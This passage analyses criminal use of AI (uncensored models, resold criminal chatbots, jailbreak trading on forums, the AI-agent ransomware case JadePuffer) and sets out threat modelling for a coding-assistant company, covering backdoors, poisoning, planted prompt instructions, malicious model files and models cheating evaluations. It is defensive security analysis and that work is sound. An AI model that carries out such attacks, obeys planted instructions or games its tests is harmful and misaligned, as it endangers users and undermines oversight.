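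These sellers also have to compete with free models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched three forums for the names of uncensored models. Of 16,106 listings, 32 were relevant, and these mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the 32 promoted products, and the other 12 gave advice on running an uncensored model at home, including how to build a substitute for a commercial criminal chatbot. ThreatDown compares GhostGPT, at $50 a week, with a free model that runs offline and leaves no records with a provider. Rapid7 finds that free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market.

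The number of uncensored models is a poor measure of crime. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study identified 11,598 on Hugging Face, and ThreatDown counted 6,644 there in July 2026. The difference isn't evidence of a decline, because the study included models that the researchers inferred to be uncensored from how developers had made them, while ThreatDown counted only models with labels such as "uncensored". The models ThreatDown counted were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days, but many people want such models for erotic role-play. The most downloaded model in the 2025 study was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that came without moderation.

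### From ChatGPT to the products of 2026

| Date | Event | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 27 February 2023 | The first malicious chatbot that Lin and colleagues found on FlowGPT | 3 months |
| January to March 2023 | A forum advertisement for a criminal alternative to ChatGPT, quoted by Hughes and colleagues | at most 4 months |
| 12 April 2023 | CodeGPT, the first paid service in *Malla* | 4 months |
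| July 2023 | WormGPT, FraudGPT and two other services | 8 months |
| August 2023 | Six more services | 9 months |
| January 2024 | Three services lose the OpenAI models they depend on | 13 months |
| November 2025 | Security companies report KawaiiGPT | 3 years |
| June 2026 | ThreatDown examines the websites of WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox | 3½ years |

The first products took four months at most to appear. The exact date depends on which forums a study covers, since the advertisement that Hughes and colleagues quote is older than any paid service in *Malla*. Sellers could move this fast because a wrapper takes little work to build, and they didn't need buyers to keep using it.

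The four websites that ThreatDown examined in 2026 are easy to find through Google and look like ordinary software companies' sites. Their code and network records show they rely on legitimate suppliers, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. After three and a half years, most of this market still consisted of reselling other companies' models.

For later AI models, the delay before criminal use depends mostly on whether criminals can get access. Sysdig reported that thieves targeted DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release. Forum users began adopting Claude widely for coding in January 2026, at about the same time as ordinary programmers. In its July 2026 report, ThreatDown expects models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos to reach criminal markets by January 2027.

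### Little change on the open forums

Hughes and colleagues made the broadest search for signs that AI had changed what criminals do. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB collection, which holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They filtered it by keyword and date to get 97,895 discussions between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 others.

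They found a lot of interest in criminal chatbots but no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot had talked about something illegal. Those who tried to write malware with a chatbot often found that the code didn't work without expert help. As the model of the work-averse attacker predicts, beginners got more out of ready-made scripts, which other users sell or give away.

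Skilled users benefited mainly because a chatbot saved them from searching the web for the cause of an error. Much of the coding they did with chatbots was for legal jobs or hobbies. AI made a bigger difference in businesses that already depended on automation and earned little from each attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud. Even there, people had to edit the output and disguise it to get past the platforms' filters.

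WormGPT and its imitators fit poorly with the earlier prediction that attacks needing skill become common once somebody sells them as a product. Criminal chatbots went on sale in 2023, but discussion of them has declined since early 2024. A product is unlikely to catch on if it works no better than what its customers already have, which was mostly the case with these chatbots.

The forum evidence better fits the prediction that criminals use public jailbreaks until developers block them. Forum users traded well-known jailbreaks in 2023. From late 2024 they complained that new ones were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week, and by 2026 their methods had become more elaborate. A jailbreak that lasts a week is not worth saving for later under any version of the waiting formula, though one kept secret may last longer. Hughes and colleagues take the complaints as evidence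 that safeguards work well enough to make large-scale misuse harder.

A later extension of the data to 10 July 2026 added another 575 discussions. Claude had become a normal tool for writing the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and forum users often announced a finished AI-coded project, then lamented in the same post that it made no money. Producing software quickly is no longer much of an advantage if everyone can do it.

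One of the researchers, Collier, had argued before ChatGPT that cybercriminals seldom invent anything, so this conclusion fits his earlier view. But Dupont and colleagues, whose data included closed forums, also found doubts about how well AI tools work, along with growing curiosity.

### When fraudsters started to talk about AI

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined how talk of AI spread within Dread, a discussion forum on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI terms. The terms appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total.

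| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | First mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 14 | 668 | April 2018 |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 6 | 90 | before ChatGPT |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 58 | 228 | August 2018 |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 5 | 25 | before ChatGPT |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 0 | 3 | May 2024 |
| Taking out the money | 11,231 | 0 | 5 | February 2025 |

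People who discussed tools and techniques were mentioning AI more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The community focused on committing bank fraud first mentioned AI 18 months after the release, and the one focused on laundering first mentioned it 27 months after.

The search terms included deepfakes, so not all of the early mentions are about language models. The terms also appear to include "KYC verification", the identity checks that banks run on new customers, which fraudsters can discuss without mentioning AI.

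Mentions of AI are concentrated in the early stages of fraud. The first three rows of the table account for 97% of them (the paper's text gives 86%, which doesn't match its own figures). The small size of the last two communities doesn't explain the difference. If they had mentioned AI at the same rate as the communities on fraud techniques, they would have done so about 30 times instead of eight.

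The gaps of 18 and 27 months are much less certain because they depend on so few mentions. If the three mentions in the bank fraud community had fallen at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, there would be about a 15% chance of none in the first 18 months. On the same assumption, the chance that none of the five mentions in the laundering community fell in the first 27 months is only about 0.2%, but it rises to 29% if all five came from a single conversation.

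If the delays are real, one explanation is that news of useful tools spreads slowly between groups that rarely mix. Almost 72% of users took part in only one stage. However, 985 people posted in both the hacking and the laundering communities, slightly more than the 895 expected by chance, so launderers could easily have heard about AI. They may have had little use for it. They may also have used chatbots for routine jobs such as translation without mentioning it, which the study would miss because it measures when people mentioned AI, not when they started to use it.

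Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that investigators watch the early stages for warning of what will reach the later ones. This is sensible as a general rule, but eight mentions are too few to estimate how much warning they would get.

### Why security companies report more change

Security companies describe a much faster change. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that attackers have gone from using AI to prepare their operations to having AI run them, and that this use has spread from states to ordinary criminals. According to TechRadar, the security company Flashpoint reports a 1,500% increase in discussion of illicit AI.

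Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, which became public in July 2026. According to Sysdig, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of the attack, including writing exploit code, stealing data and negotiating with the victim. At one point the AI rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that somebody with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same.

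The attack also had serious flaws. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel noted that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom and had not encrypted the data in a way that would allow recovery. If he is right about the address, the hacker could not have collected any money. A victim who knew the data was unrecoverable would have had little reason to pay. JadePuffer is good evidence that AI can do much of the technical work of extortion, but not that it can make extortion profitable.

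Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measures change. On Dread, monthly AI mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT, an increase of more than 1,900%, which is larger than Flashpoint's. But a topic that starts out very rare can grow this much and still be rare, and AI terms appear in only 0.3% of the forum's posts and comments.

The two sides also observe different people. Security companies investigate break-ins, including those by skilled groups that never post on an open forum. ThreatDown recounts that in May 2026 Google identified what it believes is the first exploit criminals developed with AI for a previously unknown software flaw. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of such an exploit on the forums. Both findings can be correct, because a group with a valuable exploit would want to keep it secret. A single case also can't show how many other groups can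 do the same.

Dupont and colleagues' data ends in July 2025 and most of Hughes and colleagues' data ends in December 2025, while JadePuffer and the exploit that Google found are from 2026. The data from these forum studies would not show a change in the second half of 2026.

Dupont and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because fear helps sell their products, and that researchers and journalists also inflate claims about AI. They cite a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, which experienced security professionals quickly debunked. Forecasts can also sound more certain when others repeat them. ThreatDown wrote that organisations had "perhaps six months" to prepare for much more capable criminal AI. *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* (Sivesind, 2026) then states that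 the window "is real".

Not every security company exaggerates. Sophos lists malware that sellers advertise as "AI-enabled" but says it has not validated their claims, and Rapid7 calls the market "unstable and hype-driven". ThreatDown concludes that criminals seldom train their own models, which agrees with the academic studies, even though a more alarming conclusion might have helped it sell protection.

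Criminal income would be a better test of an AI-driven boom than the amount of talk, and so far it offers little evidence of one. Flashpoint's report on the first half of 2026 cites data showing that ransom payments fell by about 8% to $820 million, according to SiliconANGLE. Only 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share ever. The average price of access to a hacked organisation fell by 69% to $439, which Flashpoint attributes to automated tools. Automation may therefore be making break-ins cheaper without making ransomware more profitable, though payments also depend on victims' backups and on policing.

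On this evidence, skilled criminals were using AI routinely by mid-2026, and a few had automated most of an attack. There is much less evidence that AI had turned many beginners into capable attackers. That could change as open models improve. Walton told Axios that hackers still tend to prefer Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take a lot of expertise and computing power to run.

### No known trade in poisoned data

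None of these studies reports anyone selling poisoned training data or a backdoored language model. The closest activity Hughes and colleagues found was among people who make money from spam websites and social media bots. Some were trying to get chatbots to recommend their brands, and they advised each other to get mentioned on sites such as Reddit and Quora. One user claimed to control more than 30% of the sources that ChatGPT cited on a niche topic, but had gained no visitors from it. As with the Pravda network, this tactic can work through a chatbot's web search without changing the model.

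The researchers searched mainly for the names of AI products and general AI terms, not for sales of poisoned data, so they could have missed an advertisement for a tampered dataset, and they would not have seen a private sale.

Still, there are good reasons to expect little trade. A buyer could not test poisoned pretraining data before paying, as they can with stolen keys. A backdoored model is easier to sell because the seller can demonstrate the trigger, but the buyer would still have to persuade victims to install it. The criminals behind the malicious add-ons on ClawHub had already persuaded victims to install them, and they used that access to deliver ordinary password-stealing malware.

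## Threat modelling with the evidence in hand

A company that sells an AI product can't prepare equally well for every kind of attack. Threat modelling is a method for deciding which attacks to prepare for first. AI companies can adapt it from ordinary software security with a few changes. One example is a small company that downloads a model with public weights, fine-tunes it on examples of programming work and sells the result as a coding assistant.

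### Six steps

The company starts by drawing the system, including every part that comes from someone else. The drawing should show the downloaded model, the training examples, the software on the training machines, the tests, the servers that run the finished model, the editor extension that customers install, and the files and web pages the assistant reads. Tests are easy to forget because they seem to check the product rather than be part of it.

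Next, the company marks the *trust boundaries*, the points where it starts to rely on something someone else controls. It crosses one when it downloads the model, and the assistant crosses another each time it opens a file that a stranger wrote. Ordinary programs can enforce such boundaries. A database, for example, can receive commands and data separately, so text a customer types never runs as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent, so defences against prompt injection reduce the risk without removing it. The company therefore also needs to limit which commands the assistant can run and which files it can open.

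The next step is to list possible attackers and what each of them wants, knows and can reach. The list should include states as well as criminals. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google sees both increasingly using generative AI in their operations. AI also makes the list longer by helping less skilled people. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares attacks on live targets by people using AI with those by autonomous agents, and found that both methods reduced the expertise an attacker needed but neither eliminated it.

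The fourth step is to estimate what each attack would cost and earn. A simple formula is

V = p × G × e^(−rT) − C,

where V is the value of the attack to the attacker, p is its chance of working, G is the gain if it works, T is the number of months until it pays, r is the attacker's monthly discount rate and C is the cost.

Suppose a fake copy of the company's extension costs $500 to make, has a 50% chance of working and would earn $10,000 within a week. A backdoor in a model that the company might download costs $5,000, has a 10% chance of working and would earn $200,000 after a year. To an impatient criminal with r = 0.1, the fake is worth about $4,400 and the backdoor about $1,000. To a patient attacker with r = 0.01, the fake is worth about $4,500 and the backdoor about $12,700. With these invented numbers, a difference in patience alone changes which attack is worth more.

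V helps predict which attacks people will try, but it doesn't measure the company's loss, which can be far larger than the attacker's gain. A thief might sell access to a customer's network for a few hundred dollars, and the company might lose that customer and many others because of the break-in that follows.

The company can now choose controls, starting with those that prevent the most loss for their price. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit project that publishes security guides, recommends assuming that the model will sometimes fail or be fooled and limiting what it can do when that happens. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle but expects companies to respond by adding approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it acts differently on every run, so companies should work on noticing failures and correcting them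 quickly. This is a good objection to approval steps, but it applies less to access limits, because an assistant that can't reach the customer's passwords can't leak them, however unpredictably it behaves.

Finally, the company revises the threat model whenever the system changes. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI. More simply, a change to the system can make an attack easier. If the company starts training on its customers' sessions, for instance, anyone who opens an account can write some of its training data, which used to require a break-in.

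### How much access attackers get

A flaw in researchers' threat models could help explain why attacks that work in experiments are rare in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the access that published attacks require with the access that companies give. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry.

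The survey covered the six most studied attacks:

- poisoning
- backdoors
- evasion, which alters an input so that the model misjudges it
- copying a model through its answers
- finding out whether a particular record was in the training data
- inferring general properties of the training data

All six were relevant, but only in the weak sense that some participants' systems gave outsiders the necessary access. Only 4.7% of participants let outsiders reach both the training data and the running model's inputs, which a backdoor normally requires. About a third let outsiders send queries and see the results, and a quarter gave them no access.

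Published poisoning attacks often assumed much more access to training data than participants reported. Of 16 poisoning studies, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed even more. But 71.6% of participants said outsiders could not access their training data. Attackers might still tamper with public data before a company collects it, though 47.1% of the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders used no public data.

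Attacks that need fewer queries are more widely usable, but the criticism about queries does not make the existing ones irrelevant. Most studies of model copying needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and only about 12% of participants set a limit in that range. However, a system that allows unlimited queries is also open to an attack that needs 1,000. Grosse and colleagues make the same allowance in one of their counts. Based on the sum of the survey's categories, such an attack could work on up to 24% of the systems, and one that needs only a handful of queries could work on at most 44%.

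The criticism about poisoning is much weaker for language models. The survey mostly describes conventional machine learning, and the researchers did not send it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. More than half of the participants used data with at most 1,000 features (measurements or values) per example. A few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model trained on the web, so researchers no longer need to assume that an attacker controls 10% of the data.

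The complaint about access still applies in a different form, because a real attacker has to get poisoned data past the developer's selection and filters. The survey's description also still fits our company, whose fine-tuning set is small and closed to outsiders.

An attacker can avoid that obstacle by poisoning a model that the company downloads. In the survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties. Grosse and colleagues tentatively suggest that limited access helps explain why AI attacks in general are rare. It may help explain why criminals rarely poison companies' own data, but it explains much less about why backdoored models are rare.

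According to Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, an attacker who already has access to a company's computers can often reach their goal more easily through that access than through a mathematical attack on the model. For example, someone who can change files on the training server has little need for carefully optimised poisoned data.

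### What the common frameworks cover

The company can take its list of threats from *STRIDE*, an older checklist for ordinary software. It names six things that can go wrong at a boundary: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Sophos applied it to the infrastructure, interface and model of an AI system, but the categories fit unevenly. Prompt injection appears under both spoofing and tampering, while repudiation contains only deepfakes. STRIDE doesn't divide a system's life into stages, so it covers evaluation only if somebody has included the tests in the system diagram.

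ATLAS, a catalogue by the US research organisation MITRE, describes known techniques for attacking AI systems. The November 2025 version contains 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. ATLAS has since moved to monthly updates and added many techniques against agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). MITRE's general catalogue, ATT&CK, also gained AI-focused techniques in October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

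The most useful part of ATLAS for ranking threats is its record of how strong the evidence is for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for the top level, so the label doesn't distinguish a single attack from thousands. But the dates when techniques move from "feasible" to "realized" could eventually show how long criminals take to adopt research, at least for attacks that become public.

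ATLAS is organised by the steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and gaining access, rather than the stages of a system's life, so it has no stage for evaluation. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) covers 93 threats and lists testing among the most targeted stages. This is weak evidence that attackers target evaluations, because more than half of the threats came from research papers, and machine-learning researchers often use "test" for any use of a trained model, as Grosse and colleagues do.

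OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks for people who build products on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the new ranking puts prompt injection first, supply-chain attacks fourth and poisoning fifth. None of the ten entries concerns evaluation. The company's assistant runs commands, so the company would also need OWASP's separate list for agents.

RAND's lifecycle guide is the only one of the four that gives evaluation a definite place in the lifecycle, and it tells developers to protect the evaluation process itself. Of the 15 families of controls in its overview, 11 apply at every stage, so checking them once is not enough. RAND orders the controls by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted sum of threats from OWASP and another catalogue, but advises organisations to adjust the order to their own situation.

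| Framework | Most useful for | Evaluation | Timing of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Finding what could go wrong at each boundary | Only if it is in the drawing | Not considered |
| ATLAS | Checking whether attackers have used a technique | No separate stage | Frequent updates, but no estimate of when an attack pays |
| OWASP Top 10 | A short list of priorities | No entry | One ranking for the product's whole life |
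| RAND | Assigning controls to stages | Part of development | Stages in order, with controls ranked by risk |

A company could start with RAND's stages, apply STRIDE at each boundary and look up the resulting threats in ATLAS. It would still have to work out when each attack is likely. The taxonomy described at the beginning is also changing. NIST (2026) is accepting comments until 18 December on a draft that focuses on agents.

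### Threats to the coding assistant

The table applies the method to our company. The entries are judgements based on the experiments and cases in earlier sections, and the costs leave out the attacker's risk of arrest.

| Stage | Likely attacker | Access needed | Cost | Time until it pays | Evidence | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Someone who plants bad examples | A public page or repository that the company uses | Low, but most attempts may fail | Months | Good experiments, no known criminal trade | Record where each example came from and review those that contact outside servers |
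| Training | A criminal who publishes a tampered model or package | An account on a sharing site | Under $100 for a simple backdoor, plus the work of gaining trust | Hours for malware, months for a backdoor | Real cases of malware, mostly experiments for backdoors | Download a fixed version from the original publisher and open it on an isolated machine |
| Evaluation | Staff who want a good score, or the model itself | The test questions or scoring program | Very low | At launch for staff, rarely for an outsider | Strong for cheating models, weak for outsiders | Keep the scoring program out of the model's reach |
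| Release | A seller of fake extensions | A marketplace account | Very low | Days | Several cases | Publish one official download page and search for imitations |
| Operation | A thief, or someone who plants instructions | An exposed key, or anything the assistant reads | Low | Hours to days | Decoys, resale shops and a worm | Limit spending per key and the assistant's permissions |

At the training stage, the company has to distinguish a model that behaves badly from a model file that contains malware. Some file formats let a file run code as soon as someone opens it. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face in early 2024, and people were still finding them a year later. Safer loading settings help, but one popular library would still open older files in the unsafe way. The malware benefits the attacker immediately, even if the company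 never uses the model.

The same survey describes attacks that appear only after a developer compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware. If our company sells a compressed model, it should test that exact version, because tests of the full model could miss a backdoor.

The table omits jailbreaks because a criminal can instead remove the refusals from the public model that the assistant was fine-tuned from. Jailbreaks would belong in the table if fine-tuning made the assistant much better at hacking than that model.

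The ranking of the threats depends on the date and the attacker. In the next table, the threat ranked 1 most deserves the company's attention.

| Threat | Criminals, launch week | Criminals, a year later | A state, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake extensions and add-ons | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Stolen keys and logins | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Malware in a downloaded model or package | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Instructions planted in code or web pages | 4 | 2 | 3 |
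| A tampered update of the real extension | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A backdoor in the model | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Tampering with the tests | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Fake extensions are the top threat in launch week if the launch attracts attention. After a year, most customers already have the real extension. An attacker who can tamper with its updates would reach all of them at once, which makes the company a better target.

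Stolen keys become more valuable as customers spend more. Planting instructions becomes more attractive to attackers as more programmers use the assistant, connect it to more tools and give it more permissions. Attackers have also had time to learn which set-up files it takes instructions from.

A backdoor still ranks near the bottom of the threats from criminals, but the company should reconsider that ranking whenever it replaces the original model. Each replacement brings in another supplier's training data, and its files may have been tampered with.

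A state might want the source code of one particular customer, such as a defence contractor. It can wait and doesn't need the attack to make money. A tampered update sent only to that customer would suit it well, as would stolen logins, which attract less attention than new malware. A backdoor rises to fourth but no higher, because even skilled state hackers mostly use known methods, which would usually reach the customer sooner.

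The state column is the least certain, because there are hardly any public cases to check it against and a state's priorities depend on its goal. A state that wanted to sabotage many companies in a future crisis could make the backdoor its top priority, and might then also tamper with the tests to keep the backdoor hidden.

### Observed attacks or the worst case

OWASP's 2026 list contains the clearest public example of a disagreement about how to rank threats. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to the classified incidents.

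The practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning wrong answers that people or programs act on, ranked near the top by incidents, although the practitioners voted it near the bottom.

OWASP explains the gap by saying that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and treats the low count as proof that the defences work. The count would also be low if few criminals tried prompt injection, or if vulnerability databases seldom recorded a weakness that all language models share. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many attempts they block. The high count for misinformation is weak evidence about attackers, because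 a model can give a wrong answer without being attacked.

The best argument for ranking by observed attacks is that criminals mostly repeat what already works. Last year's cases are therefore a good guide to next month's, and a small company that protects its keys will prevent losses that would otherwise be almost certain. Worst cases are a much weaker guide, because almost any threat can look catastrophic if one assumes a skilled attacker and enough bad luck, and the company can't afford to defend against all of them.

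Those who prefer the worst case point out that some losses are too large to learn from. Suppose a tampered update would cost the company $50 million and put it out of business. The expected loss is $50,000 a year if the annual chance is one in 1,000, and $500,000 if it is one in 100. Ten years without an incident would be about 99% likely at the lower rate and 90% likely at the higher one, so the company can't tell from its own experience which rate is right. Records from other companies help only if victims notice such attacks and report them. Some controls also have to be in place early, because a developer can't remove a poisoned document from a model it has already trained, whereas it can cancel a stolen key within minutes.

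Both arguments are sound, and fixed weights such as OWASP's don't reconcile them. It would be better to estimate, for each threat, how likely an attack is to be recorded. If victims notice and report half of all fake extensions but only 2% of backdoors, ten recorded cases of each would imply about 20 fake extensions and 500 backdoors. Recorded cases should therefore count for more when most attacks become public than when most stay hidden. Nobody knows the reporting rates, but even a rough guess is better than giving the records the same weight for every threat.

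The right balance also depends on who is choosing. Our small company should spend most of its budget on attacks that criminals already carry out, because a bad month of such attacks could ruin it. The developer of the original model should put more emphasis on the worst case, since a backdoor in its weights would spread to every company that builds on them.

The two methods sometimes lead to the same control. OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. This risk rose from sixth to third on the 2026 list, and both the vote and the incidents supported the change. An assistant with fewer permissions does less damage whether the cause is a common planted instruction, a rare backdoor or its own mistake, so the company can reduce permissions without first deciding which threat is most likely.
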